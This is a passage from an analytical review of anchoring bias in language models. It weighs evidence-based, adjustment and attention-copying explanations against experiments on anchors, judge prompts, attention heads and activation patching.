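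Solving the formula for σₐ shows how reliable the model would have to consider the anchor. An index of 0.40 implies that σₐ is about 1.2 times σₚ, so the anchor would be nearly as good a guide as the model's own knowledge. That much trust is plausible for a figure from a quiz writer, but much too high for one from a slot machine. For Qwen3-8B, which had an index of 0.946 for numbers from a random generator, σₐ would be about a quarter of σₚ. No sensible reader would trust a random generator four times as much as their own knowledge. If Qwen3-8B treats the number as evidence, it does so by habit, without judging the source.

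### Why absurd values should have little effect

With a fixed σₐ, the formula makes an anchor's effect grow steadily with its distance from the prior estimate, however absurd the anchor is. A sensible reader would also consider that the number may have nothing to do with the question. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the anchor is a real hint, as above, and a 50% chance that it is unrelated and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000. The prior mean is still 70, with a standard deviation of 15.

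| Anchor | Chance that it is a real hint, after seeing it | Answer if it must be a hint | Answer if it may be irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| 150 | 9% | 98.8 | 72.5 |
| 200 | less than 0.01% | 116.8 | 70.0 |

A real hint would rarely be as far from 70 as 150 is, so a value of 150 is a sign that the number is irrelevant. As the anchor moves further from 70, its effect should therefore grow at first and then shrink to nothing, whereas on the adjustment account it should grow and then level off.

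People don't discount reliably in this way, as the strong effect of Strack and Mussweiler's implausible anchors showed.

If the model treats the number as evidence, an anchor should shift its answer less when the model is certain, more when the source seems reliable, and very little when the value is absurd.

### Certainty and accuracy

The main test of the first prediction is *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*. Owusu and Feldman took 50 questions and their anchors from a collection of human anchoring experiments, and put sentences such as "The slot machine stopped on 64" before the questions. They tested six models with seven or eight billion weights: a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a "distilled" model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. DeepSeek had trained the distilled models on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

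For every question, Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability the model gave to each of nine candidate values, with and without the anchor, rather than having it write a free answer. For the question of how old Gandhi was when he died, the candidates ranged from 64 to 79, and the two anchors were 64 and 79. They measured certainty as the probability of the top candidate without an anchor. They measured susceptibility as the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moves between candidates when the anchor appears.

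Models that were more certain moved less. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a shift in probability that was 3.7 percentage points smaller (coefficient −0.037, p = 0.001). Accuracy made no significant difference once the analysis included certainty (p = 0.48). The results held up when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions.

Both findings fit the evidence account well. The formula includes the spread of the prior but not its distance from the truth, so an anchor should have as little effect on a confident model when it is wrong as when it is right. The finding on accuracy is weaker, partly because the candidate answers limit how wrong a model can be. Gandhi died at 78, so even a model that put all its probability on 64 would be off by only 18%. Also, in one of the six models, the instruction-tuned Qwen, larger errors did go with significantly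 larger shifts.

The link with certainty seems to be stronger after post-training (instruction tuning or distillation). When Owusu and Feldman pooled the models, the coefficient was a negligible −0.012 for base models, compared with −0.084 for instruction-tuned models and −0.066 for distilled ones. The results for individual models are less clear.

| Model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.055 | −0.023 |
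| Instruction-tuned | −0.053 | −0.084 |
| Distilled | −0.066 | −0.017 |

Tuning made almost no difference to Llama, and the link was weakest in the distilled Qwen model. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models' confidence scales differ, which would hide the link when their results are pooled. Post-training may therefore make certainty easier to compare between models without making any one model better at weighing anchors.

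The relationship with certainty also doesn't favor the evidence account over the adjustment account. Both predict it, and Owusu and Feldman themselves suggest a parallel with Lieder's resource-rational model.

An anchor that always gave the same push would still produce this relationship. Suppose there are only two candidate answers and the anchor adds 1 to the logit of the less likely one. If the likelier answer had a probability of 90%, that probability falls to 77%, a drop of 13 percentage points. If it had a probability of 60%, that falls to 36%, a drop of 24 points. A component that copied the number with constant strength could supply this push. So could weighing evidence, because Bayes' rule also adds a fixed amount to the log-odds when the strength of the evidence is fixed. Measuring the change in log-odds would show whether more confident models receive a smaller push or whether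 the same push changes their probabilities less.

Certainty can also be a proxy for how far a model has got in its reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a one-sentence claim into an agent's reasoning that its second-choice action was correct. More confident agents changed their choice less often (a correlation of −0.42). But agents also grow more confident as they reason, and the correlation shrank to −0.18 after the researchers controlled for how far the reasoning had got.

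### The greater pull of high anchors

Owusu and Feldman found that high anchors moved more probability than low ones, and the difference was significant in four of the six models. It was largest at medium certainty. They measured the shift by total variation distance, which depends on how much probability moves and not on how far. The choice between absolute and proportional scales can produce a similar asymmetry in estimates, so it doesn't directly explain this one.

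The evidence account could explain the asymmetry. The anchors came from experiments on people, so the high and low anchors may not be equally far from a model's own answer. In the Gandhi example, the high anchor, 79, is one year from the truth, and the low anchor is 14 years from it. A model with a rough idea of the answer should therefore give more weight to 79. The asymmetry would follow if high anchors were generally closer to the models' unanchored estimates, and the existing data could show whether they were.

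Another possibility is that a large number is more likely to be in a text for a purpose, because small numbers often appear incidentally, such as in page numbers and lists. This might matter for a pair such as 5 and 5,000, but hardly for 64 and 79.

Neither explanation accounts for the direction of the shifts. Low anchors moved the base models' average estimates towards the anchor on 92% of questions. In the instruction-tuned models, the figure was 64% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, which is no better than chance. The low anchors therefore changed the tuned Qwen model's answers without tending to lower them. A weak hint should shift answers slightly towards the anchor, so this looks more like general instability, as Owusu and Feldman acknowledge.

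### Reliable sources and absurd values

The slot-machine experiment can't test the prediction about absurd values, because every anchor was also one of the candidates. Studies in which a document or a tool proposes an answer come closer to testing it. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models documents in which they had altered the answer to a question, sometimes by multiplying it by a factor between 0.1 and 10. The more extreme the alteration, the less often the models adopted it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when the document gave that dose, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

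Models were also less likely to adopt the document's answer when they had assigned a higher probability to their own. On the most sensitive set of questions, the likelihood fell by 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in that probability. Even so, when GPT-4o's original answer was right and the document's was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 61% of the time. This may have been reasonable, since the standard prompt included an instruction to use the retrieved text.

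Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test, with more than ten million trials on twelve models. In one of their examples, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. They compare the odds between the proposed answer and the correct one before and after the report:

final log-odds = k × prior log-odds + strength of the evidence

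A model that follows Bayes' rule has k = 1, so its prior preference counts in full. In the nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic, k was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model initially favours 127 over 137 by 20 to 1, a k of 0.4 reduces that preference to about 3.3 to 1 before the model takes the calculator's report into account. Prior certainty therefore still limits the report's influence, but less than it would under Bayes' rule.

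All nine models gave less weight to their own prior view when the number came from a tool than from a user. They were also more likely to adopt a wrong value from a user who wrote "my calculator showed" than from one who wrote "I believe the answer is". As in *ClashEval*, plausible errors were the most persuasive. On word problems, the models accepted near misses most often and values wrong by a factor of ten least often.

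These results support all three predictions, but another finding suggests that models weigh the number only superficially. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed solutions to logic problems, and separately gave them the same solutions while they were solving the problems. The models adopted 93 to 100% of the solutions that they had correctly rejected when checking them. A model's judgment of a number may therefore have little influence on whether it uses that number. For example, a model that can correctly state that a slot machine has nothing to do with pelicans might still shift its answer in response to the slot machine's number.

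However, a calculator's report is a proposed answer to the question, unlike the slot machine's number. Jhang's experiment is a closer test of the source because it described the same numbers as random or reliable. The models in it differed in how they responded.

### When using the number is reasonable

Ignoring an informative number is a mistake, so whether a shift is a bias depends on how much a reader who knew only the prompt could learn from the number. If the prompt says the number is random, the right weight is zero, but in several studies that report anchoring bias, the number should get some weight.

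Language models are often used to grade the output of other models. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts also said that the text was a revision and gave a "prior score", drawn at random from below the acceptance threshold of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with this addition than they did without it. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B.

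The scores were random, but the models had no information indicating that. A human grader who learned that a colleague had given an earlier draft 2 out of 5 would probably look harder for faults, and would have some reason to. The earlier score is weak evidence about the current draft, because the author may have fixed the problems.

A follow-up by Kapetanovic and colleagues allows a rough check on whether the models averaged the two scores, as the precision formula requires. GPT-4.1 graded one summary repeatedly with prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9. Its mean score fell from 4.25 to 3.82, which is 24% of the distance to the average prior score. The formula then implies that each extra point of prior score should raise the new score by 0.24 points. The actual increase was close to this, at 0.27 points.

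The formula failed for a piece of creative writing. GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was shown a prior score, but the underlying probabilities were almost the same whether that score was 1 or 3.9. All the prior scores were below the threshold, so perhaps only the earlier rejection mattered. When the model was warned to disregard earlier scores while grading the summary, the size of the prior score also stopped mattering, but showing one still lowered the grade by 0.46 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that their prompt also added the attempt number, so the prior score may not explain the whole drop.

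They then tested labels instead of scores, using 441 messages that an older model had sorted into three categories for a compliance system. GPT-4.1 corrected 11% of the older model's mistakes when it was shown that model's labels, compared with 22% when it was shown no label. For messages the older model had labeled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

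The apparent harm comes from an experiment in which every label GPT-4.1 saw was wrong, so we don't know whether the older model's real labels would have raised or lowered its overall accuracy. In ordinary use, the older model was right on 49.7% of the messages. GPT-4.1 without any label was right on 48.8%, across both groups combined. Since the older model was about as accurate as GPT-4.1, a good deal of deference to its labels would have been sensible.

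Hiding earlier judgements from a grader can still make sense. A second opinion is useful mainly because it is independent, so it loses much of its value if the first grader's judgement influences it, even when that influence makes each separate judgement more accurate. The fault then lies in the design of the workflow, not in the model's reasoning. Designers sometimes want this influence. For example, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) shows a grader an example that already has a score to make its use of the scale more consistent.

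Yang's proofreading experiment is an even clearer case of a reasonable hint. A reader told that a passage contains "exactly" six errors would normally assume that somebody had counted them. In the formula, σₐ is close to zero, so it made sense for the GPT and Claude models to follow the stated number as closely as they did.

Some models counted more accurately when given a false number. GPT-5.4's unaided counts were so inaccurate that it got closer to the true number by repeating the inflated one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average overcount also fell, from 2.9 errors to 1.9, when Yang overstated the true number by two.

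But the number helped the models get the total right much more than it helped them find the errors. In a second test, on 83 passages, Yang compared prompts that stated the correct number with prompts that gave none. The correct number raised the models' average score for the count by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. It is reasonable to trust the stated total, but not to invent errors to reach it, as GPT-4o did, because the total isn't evidence that any particular phrase is wrong.

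## The attention account

On the attention account, attention heads pass the anchor to the answer position, which raises the probability of that number or of numbers near it. In this account, the model neither tests whether the anchor could be the true value nor starts from the anchor and adjusts. When GPT-4o invented errors to match a stated total, the total may have influenced the answer in this way, without the model assessing what it was evidence for.

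The best evidence for the attention account comes from results that don't easily fit the other explanations. An attention head can copy a number attributed to a slot machine even if the prompt doesn't ask the model to compare that number with the answer. Qwen3-8B's answers shifted almost as much as the randomly generated numbers in its prompts. This is hard to defend as a use of evidence, but it is unsurprising if the description of a number's source doesn't affect copying. Copying also requires no relevant knowledge, so it should be strongest for invented quantities, where the model has little else to base an answer on.

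It is less clear why comparison questions usually have larger effects than incidental anchors. Perhaps heads attend more strongly to the number when it is close to the answer and next to the same noun, as 2500 is in the fjord prompt.

### Numerical priming in people

Psychologists have proposed a similar explanation called numerical priming. A number someone has just seen comes to mind easily, so they are more likely to give it, or a number close to it, as an answer to an unrelated question. The usual evidence is Wilson and colleagues' 1996 finding that uninformative numbers can influence people who never compared them with anything.

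Brewer and Chapman reported in 2002 that the effect was fragile. Bahník (2021) cites their paper and several later ones in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, and concludes that numerical priming probably plays little part in most anchoring and that the studies supporting it tend not to replicate.

Bahník's own experiment gives a further reason for doubt. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, 512 people spun three on-screen digit wheels to get a random number from 1 to 1,000, then judged whether the object's size in metres was above or below it. Afterwards they estimated all 13 sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions separated each number from the matching estimate. Going from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised estimates by about 234 metres, an anchoring index of roughly 0.23. The anchor for the preceding object had no reliable effect (18 metres,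 with a 95% interval from −10 to 46). If a number worked only by being fresh in the mind, later numbers should have displaced it.

A language model's prompt keeps all 13 numbers intact, and a head can attend to the first as easily as the last, so the fragility of priming in people is weak evidence against copying in models. Running the same experiment on a language model could help distinguish two mechanisms. If heads make every number in the prompt more likely, each estimate should shift towards all 13 anchors. If they retrieve the number next to the object's name, each estimate should follow only its own anchor, as people's estimates did.

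Other human evidence gives more support to the idea that the number itself affects the estimate. Bahník describes experiments by Mochon and Frederick in which people compared the price of either a camera or a GPS device with an anchor, then estimated the price of the camera. The anchor had a similar effect in both cases. Mochon and Frederick think the anchor changes how large other values on the same scale seem, so it should usually have no effect on an estimate made on a different scale.

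### What a change of units would reveal

The lengths 7300 m and 7.3 km are identical, but Wong and Kwong (2000) found that they have different effects as anchors. People therefore seem to respond to the numeral itself as well as to the length.

Changing the units could also show what attention heads pass on. Suppose a prompt mentions an unrelated road and then asks for a tunnel's length in kilometres. If the prompt doesn't mention the road, the model answers 4 (an invented figure).

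| What the heads pass on | After a road of 7.3 km | After a road of 7300 m |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens | More answers of exactly 7.3 | More answers starting with the same tokens, such as 7300 |
| The size of the numeral | Answers somewhat above 4 | Answers far above 4 |
| The length | Answers somewhat above 4 | The same shift as for 7.3 km |

The answers that copying would favour depend on the tokenizer. In Qwen models, the anchors 7.3 km and 7300 m both begin with the token 7, so copying only the first token would favour answers such as 7 or 70 after either one. In Llama 3.1 8B, 7300 begins with the token 730. If that model often answered 730 km after reading about a road of 7300 m, but not after one of 7.3 km, that would be clear evidence of copying.

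The evidence and selective accessibility accounts both predict roughly equal shifts, because the two expressions give the same hint and fit the same facts. But a small difference wouldn't refute the evidence account, because a writer who chooses metres may seem more exact, and Zhang and Schwarz found that precise numbers from a person have more influence. Nobody appears to have published this test on language models.

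In the experiments by Owusu and colleagues, the model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, so it can't produce the answer by directly copying the anchor's tokens. Some component has to find the option that contains the anchor and make its letter more likely. That component could still be matching strings, since the anchor appears in the options exactly as it does in the slot-machine sentence.

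### Words that become likelier by being in the prompt

There is good evidence that models favour tokens simply because they have already appeared. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this "contextual entrainment" in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They placed a short context before a question and measured how it changed the score of a word from that context. In one condition, the context was a single random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh. Such words became more likely in all five models tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Distracting words typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could multiply this by 10 to 100.

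Even a hundredfold increase rarely changes the answer when the starting probability is 0.001%. The same increase would matter much more for a number that was already plausible. For example, multiplying the odds by 10 raises a probability of 0.01% to about 0.1%, but raises a probability of 5% to 34%. If models copy anchors, then absurd anchors should have little effect, and the answers of uncertain models should be easier to shift. The evidence account makes the same predictions for different reasons.

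Niu and colleagues then searched for the heads responsible and, for questions about capital cities, identified 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. A sentence about another country's capital normally raised that city's logit by 4.2. When they set the output of the 36 heads to zero, the increase was only 0.1. The model remained about as good at other tasks. The distracting sentence changed the probabilities, but the correct capital had the highest score throughout.

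The copying depends partly on meaning, since false contexts, such as "Japan is in Africa", had a stronger effect than true ones. Niu and colleagues also found different sets of attention heads, ranging in size from 30 to 110, for different kinds of fact. This might suggest that there is no general copying mechanism.

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) found more overlap. They used a mixture of 19 kinds of relation, such as countries and capitals or objects and colours, to find 80 heads, 75 of which also turned up in at least one search that used a single relation. Some of these heads would plausibly also copy a slot machine's number.

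*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 models. The effect was weaker in larger models, which matches the pattern on SynAnchors. Between 2 and 4% of the attention heads controlled it.

Niu and colleagues and Zheng and Shi tested words such as "Tokyo", which have no numerical order, so their studies leave open how a number in the prompt affects the likelihood of nearby values. Entrainment can explain why a model answers 114 more often after reading 114. Explaining why 110 would also become more likely requires an additional mechanism, such as heads that carry a rough magnitude.

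### Heads that repeat a wrong count

The closest evidence about numbers comes from models that process images as well as text. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three such models on images of objects they had counted correctly when asked directly. The prompt then overstated the count by one to five, for example by asking them to describe four waterlilies when the image contained three.

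The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average, which removes the head's information about the particular prompt. They selected the heads for which this most often restored the true count, then replaced the outputs of those heads together. The table gives the percentage of responses that repeated the prompt's false count.

| Model | Heads removed | No heads removed | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
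|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6% | 1.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5% | 3.2% | 54.6% |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1% | 10.2% | 58.3% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. Removing the selected heads also raised the share of correct counts to between 71% and 78%. The models could still count when the prompt contained no false number.

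The prompts always used digits, but wrong counts written as words made up 46% of LLaVA-OneVision's numerical responses, compared with 8% for wrong counts in digits. Copying the token "4" can't produce "four", so this model must have passed on the number's value. Removing the heads cut the share of wrong counts in words to 15%, which suggests that the heads carry this value.

Janus-Pro behaved differently, with wrong digits falling from 43% to 3% but wrong words only from 25% to 23%, although many of the remaining wrong words were new miscounts rather than repetitions. Its attention heads seem to copy the written form more. Models may differ in whether they copy tokens or numbers.

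Neither pattern shows that a rough sense of size is passed on, because "four" is still exactly the number in the prompt. The heads aren't specific to numbers either, since removing them also made the models much less likely to repeat a false colour. The count in a request to describe "the 4 waterlilies" is a claim about the image, so it isn't an irrelevant number.

*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a different phenomenon. When asked to estimate the slant of dotted surfaces, vision-language models gave answers that clustered on a few values, such as 0° and 45°, whatever the true slant. The researchers removed each of 576 attention heads in one Qwen model and 784 in another, one at a time, and no single removal ended the clustering.

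They call these favoured values "anchors", but the values need not come from the prompt. A model that tends to answer 45° whatever the prompt doesn't need an attention head to copy 45 from it. In one case, removing a head made the model start answering −23, an example value from the prompt, which is closer to ordinary anchoring. The negative result would be weak evidence against the attention account in any case, because several heads may do the same job, and removing one leaves the others in place.

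### Suppressing heads in a price negotiation

After its haggling study, Takenami's group at Kyoto University tested attention heads directly in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* (武並 [Takenami], Huang et al., 2026). The group suspected that a buyer model overpays because it attends too much to the seller's opening price and too little to its own target price.

They used Qwen2.5-32B as both buyer and seller in three kinds of negotiation. In the ordinary kind, the seller had no instructions about anchoring. In another, its prompt told it to use anchoring. In the last, the seller had the same instruction and the buyer's prompt included a warning about it. For each of the buyer's 2,560 attention heads, they calculated a score from the negotiation transcripts:

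attention preference = average attention to the sentence with the seller's opening price − average attention to the sentence with the buyer's target price

The average covers every message in the dialogue. A positive score means the head attends more to the seller's price. The researchers subtracted each head's score in negotiations with a warning from its score in matching negotiations without one. They ranked the heads by this difference, so the highest-ranked heads were those whose attention shifted most from the seller's price towards the buyer's target when the buyer was warned about the tactic.

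The researchers used 128 of 322 scenarios to rank the heads and 64 to decide how many to suppress and how strongly. The best setting reduced the output of ten heads to 1% of normal. They tested this setting on the remaining 130 scenarios, with an unmodified seller.

As in the haggling study, a score of 1 means paying the target price and 0 means paying the limit, so a negative score means paying more than the limit.

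| Buyer | Ordinary negotiation | Seller anchors | Seller anchors, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −0.09 ± 0.67 | −0.55 ± 0.60 | −0.34 ± 0.59 |
| Ten random heads suppressed | −0.10 ± 0.57 | −0.56 ± 0.61 | −0.35 ± 0.56 |
| Ten selected heads suppressed | −0.03 ± 0.57 | −0.42 ± 0.56 | −0.26 ± 0.61 |

For a buyer with a target of $100 and a limit of $120, a score of −0.55 means paying $131, and −0.42 means paying $128.40. Suppressing random heads made almost no difference. Suppressing the selected heads barely changed the model's scores on two general tests of knowledge and conversation, so the buyer hadn't simply become incoherent.

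武並 and colleagues conclude that the selected heads cause the anchoring effect, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppressing these heads also raised the buyer's score in ordinary negotiations, from −0.09 to −0.03, so part of the improvement may come from harder bargaining in general. Anchoring lowered the score by 0.46 points for the unmodified buyer and by 0.39 for the buyer with suppressed heads, so suppression reduced the effect by only 15%. This comparison could understate the benefit of suppression, because an ordinary seller also names an opening price, which may act as an anchor. Still, it is hard to argue that the ten heads account for most of the effect.

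Chance could account for much of these changes. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the 130 negotiations, the rise from −0.55 to −0.42 is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The drop in the loss from anchoring, from 0.46 to 0.39, is less than one standard error. Comparing matching scenarios might be more precise, but the researchers report no significance test.

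The control is also weak. It consists of one random set of ten heads, none of them before layer 7, whereas three of the selected heads are in layers 1 to 3. Changes that early can affect everything the model computes afterwards. The researchers also chose the number of heads and the suppression strength that gave the best buyer score for the selected heads, then applied the same settings to the random ones. Several random sets from matching layers would show how unusual the result is.

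A more basic problem is that the ranking used to choose the heads favours those that respond to information about the seller's tactics. Such heads may be giving less weight to an unreliable source, which is closer to the evidence account. A head that always attends strongly to the seller's price and passes it on regardless of the warning would rank low, because its attention to the price doesn't change, even though it is exactly the kind of head that the attention account describes.

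Attention weights can also be a poor guide to what a head does. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* found no consistent link between where its influential heads attended and whether the model copied the prompt. It therefore studied the heads by comparing the model's behaviour before and after removing them.

Finally, an asking price is relevant to the buyer. It is evidence of what the seller might accept, and a buyer that ignored it completely would negotiate badly. The buyer in this study clearly gave it too much weight, since the buyer exceeded its own limit. But the heads that handle an offer in a dialogue may not be the ones that let the number 114 from a slot machine affect an answer about a pelican. The suppression was also a weaker remedy than warning the buyer, which raised the score to −0.34.

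### Attributing a shift to the anchor

*Anchors in the Machine* instead measures how much the anchor contributes to an answer's probability without looking inside the model. It borrows from the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player's share is how much the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

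*Anchors in the Machine* treats four parts of the prompt as the players: the opening scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor. The payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. The three parts other than the anchor can be present or absent in eight combinations. The method calculates how much adding the anchor changes the payoff in each combination, then averages the eight changes.

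The study calls the result a Shapley value, but an equal average of this kind is strictly a Banzhaf value. A Shapley value would give a weight of one quarter to adding the anchor to an empty prompt, one quarter to adding it to the otherwise complete prompt, and one twelfth to each of the six cases in between. The distinction matters because an anchor without a question is a strange prompt, and the Shapley value would give that case twice as much weight as the equal average does.

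The study calculated these values for every answer from 0% to 100% in six small open models, then compared the averages under high and low anchors. In Gemma-2B, the high anchor raised the expected answer by as much as 36 points when the anchors were 55 points apart. The anchor's contribution was also usually larger when the anchor was high. In most cases, GPT-Neo-125M's expected answer rose too, by about 4 to 10 points, but the anchor's contribution was smaller under the high anchor on eight of the ten questions.

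This disagreement is possible because the method averages over all 101 answers. Suppose a high anchor raises the log-probability of every percentage by 1 and a low anchor raises it by 0.5. The high anchor makes the larger contribution, but neither anchor changes the relative probabilities of the answers, so the expected answer stays the same. The average therefore shows whether an anchor makes percentages in general more likely, but not whether it favours percentages close to it.

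The contributions to individual answers would be more useful. They should peak sharply at the anchor if the model copies it, and decline gradually with distance from the anchor if the model passes on its approximate magnitude. The method already produces these values, so the analysis would be easy to add.

On the original wheel-of-fortune question, Llama-2-7B's expected answer rose by 62.84 points, giving an index of 1.14. Copying alone can't explain this, because a model that always repeated the anchor would have an index of 1. The study suggests that the model had seen the experiment in training, and excludes the question from its overall scores for all six models.

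This kind of attribution can't distinguish between the four accounts, and the study makes no claim about internal mechanisms. Deleting the anchor from the prompt removes all its effects on the answer, so the method will measure a contribution from the anchor whether the model copies the number, weighs it as a hint or uses it to recall facts.

### Why finding the heads isn't enough

The same difficulty applies to studies of attention heads. Since every account needs attention to carry information between tokens, an attention route could implement each of the other three:

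- Heads could deliver the anchor to the final position, where later layers move it part of the way towards a more plausible value. This would be adjustment.
- Heads could bring the anchor to the second mention of "fjords", where it changes which facts the feed-forward blocks retrieve. This would be selective accessibility.
- Heads could read the number along with the description of its source and pass on less of it when the source is unreliable. This would be the evidence account.

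The attention account fits particularly well with the evidence account because an attention head computes a weighted average. If its weights reflected how reliable each piece of information was, the head would be doing much the same calculation as the precision formula.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. "Attention heads cause anchoring" is mostly about parts, while the other three accounts concern procedures or the reasons for them. They could all be true of the same heads.

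Switching heads off can identify useful components, but it doesn't fully show how the model resolves the competition between answers either, as Zheng and Shi say of their own experiments. When they removed their 80 shared heads, the correct answer regained, on average, almost one and a half times the lead it had lost to the distractor. The heads were evidently doing something besides carrying the distractor, or removing them had side effects.

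The attention account is a rival to the other accounts only if it specifies what the attention heads carry and what determines how strongly they carry it. The heads could carry the anchor's value, or its rough size, in a form that directly raises the scores of matching answers. The strength of this effect would also have to depend on features such as position and wording, and not on whether the number is plausible or its source reliable. This version is testable, so it is much more useful than the observation that attention is involved.

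Jhang's pairs of prompts, which describe the same number as either random or reliable, would test the claim about sources. If the relevant heads shift the answer equally in both cases, they are copying the number. If they shift it less when the number is described as random, they are part of a process that weighs evidence, even if badly.

Researchers could also block particular routes, for example by letting only the answer position attend to the anchor. If the anchor still shifted the answer, that would favour direct transfer. If the shift disappeared, the model might have used the anchor to retrieve something at an intermediate word, although a chain of heads could also have relayed the number unchanged.

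Researchers could help resolve that ambiguity by moving the heads' output to a different question. They could record the output while a model answers the fjord question with an anchor of 2500, then insert it while the model estimates the number of bridges in a city. Answers near 2500 should become more likely if the heads carry the number, but the bridge estimate should hardly change if they carry facts about Norway's coastline.

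## What tracing the anchor through the network shows

The proposed test with the bridge question is a form of activation patching, which inserts an internal state from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If inserting a state from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that state carries information about the landmark. Patching can't detect parts of the network that only represent what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a place, because those parts are in much the same state in both runs. The result of a patching experiment therefore depends on how the two prompts differ.

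### Scrambling the anchor and restoring it

Huang and colleagues applied the technique to anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose ten SynAnchors questions on which the model had already shown the effect, six with a comparison question and four with an incidental anchor. Each test had three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the full prompt, including the anchor, and the researchers save its internal states.
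2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of selected tokens, such as the anchor, "higher", "lower" and the subject of the question.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer.

The score for each state is how much closer the restored run comes to the clean one:

effect of restoring = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored)

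Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer in two runs:

D(P, Q) = Σ P ln(P ÷ Q)

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

On comparison questions, restoring the attention states at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" clearly brought the output closer to the clean run. Restoring the states at the subject of the second question had about as much effect, and more in the feed-forward blocks. Restoring those at the model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had almost no effect. For incidental anchors, there was some effect, though less than for the subject of the question. The states at all these anchor-related tokens mattered mainly before the middle of the network's 32 layers. Huang and colleagues therefore call anchoring shallow and place it mostly in the early layers, where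 the model combines neighbouring tokens into meaningful units.

### Why an early effect need not be shallow

The anchor's state can influence the answer only if a later attention head reads it. Suppose a head in layer 12 copies the number from the anchor's position to the end of the prompt. Restoring the anchor's state at layer 5 gives that head the right number to copy. Restoring it at layer 25 comes too late, because the head has already copied the scrambled version. The effect of restoring the anchor's state would therefore fade after layer 12, even if the model kept processing the number at other positions through the remaining 20 layers.

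Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched activations in several models while they answered arithmetic questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the tokens for the two numbers mattered at the start of the network. Attention then carried information about them to the last token, mostly in layers 11 to 18, and feed-forward blocks around layer 20 produced the result.

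To check that these later blocks held the result and not just the two numbers, Stolfo and colleagues also tested pairs of sums with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. For these pairs, the second half of the network at the last token accounted for 4.4% of the total feed-forward effect, down from 40.2% when the answers differed. Someone who examined only the tokens for 25 and 7 would have concluded that addition was shallow too.

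Huang and colleagues did not single out the last token, where the answer forms, so any late processing there would appear only in their average over the remaining tokens. Their result does show that the anchor's own position stops mattering early, but most accounts of anchoring would predict that.

For comparison questions, Huang and colleagues traced only the anchor's first token. Llama 3.1 splits 2500 into 250 and 0, so the state at 250 can't yet include the fact that the number is in the thousands. The state at the following 0 can include it, but they didn't trace that state separately. Three-digit incidental anchors such as 114 avoid this problem because they are a single token.

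### Importance is not the same as pull

KL divergence measures whether the output returns to what it was, but it doesn't measure whether the answer moves towards the anchor. Suppose the anchor is 2,500 and the model is choosing between 2,000 and 1,200 fjords. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Run | Token for 2,000 | Token for 1,200 | Anything else | Divergence from clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
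| Clean | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| Corrupted | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.335 |
| Restored, state A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.026 |
| Restored, state B | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.026 |

Both restorations score 0.309, but state A favours the answer closer to the anchor and state B favours the one further away.

This matters most for "higher" and "lower". Both words are in every comparison question, whether the anchor is high or low, so on their own they can't explain why a high anchor produces a higher answer. They may matter because they mark the question as a comparison, or because noise on two prominent words disrupts the prompt. Huang and colleagues interpret their influence as a shallow form of selective accessibility, but the measure can't confirm this.

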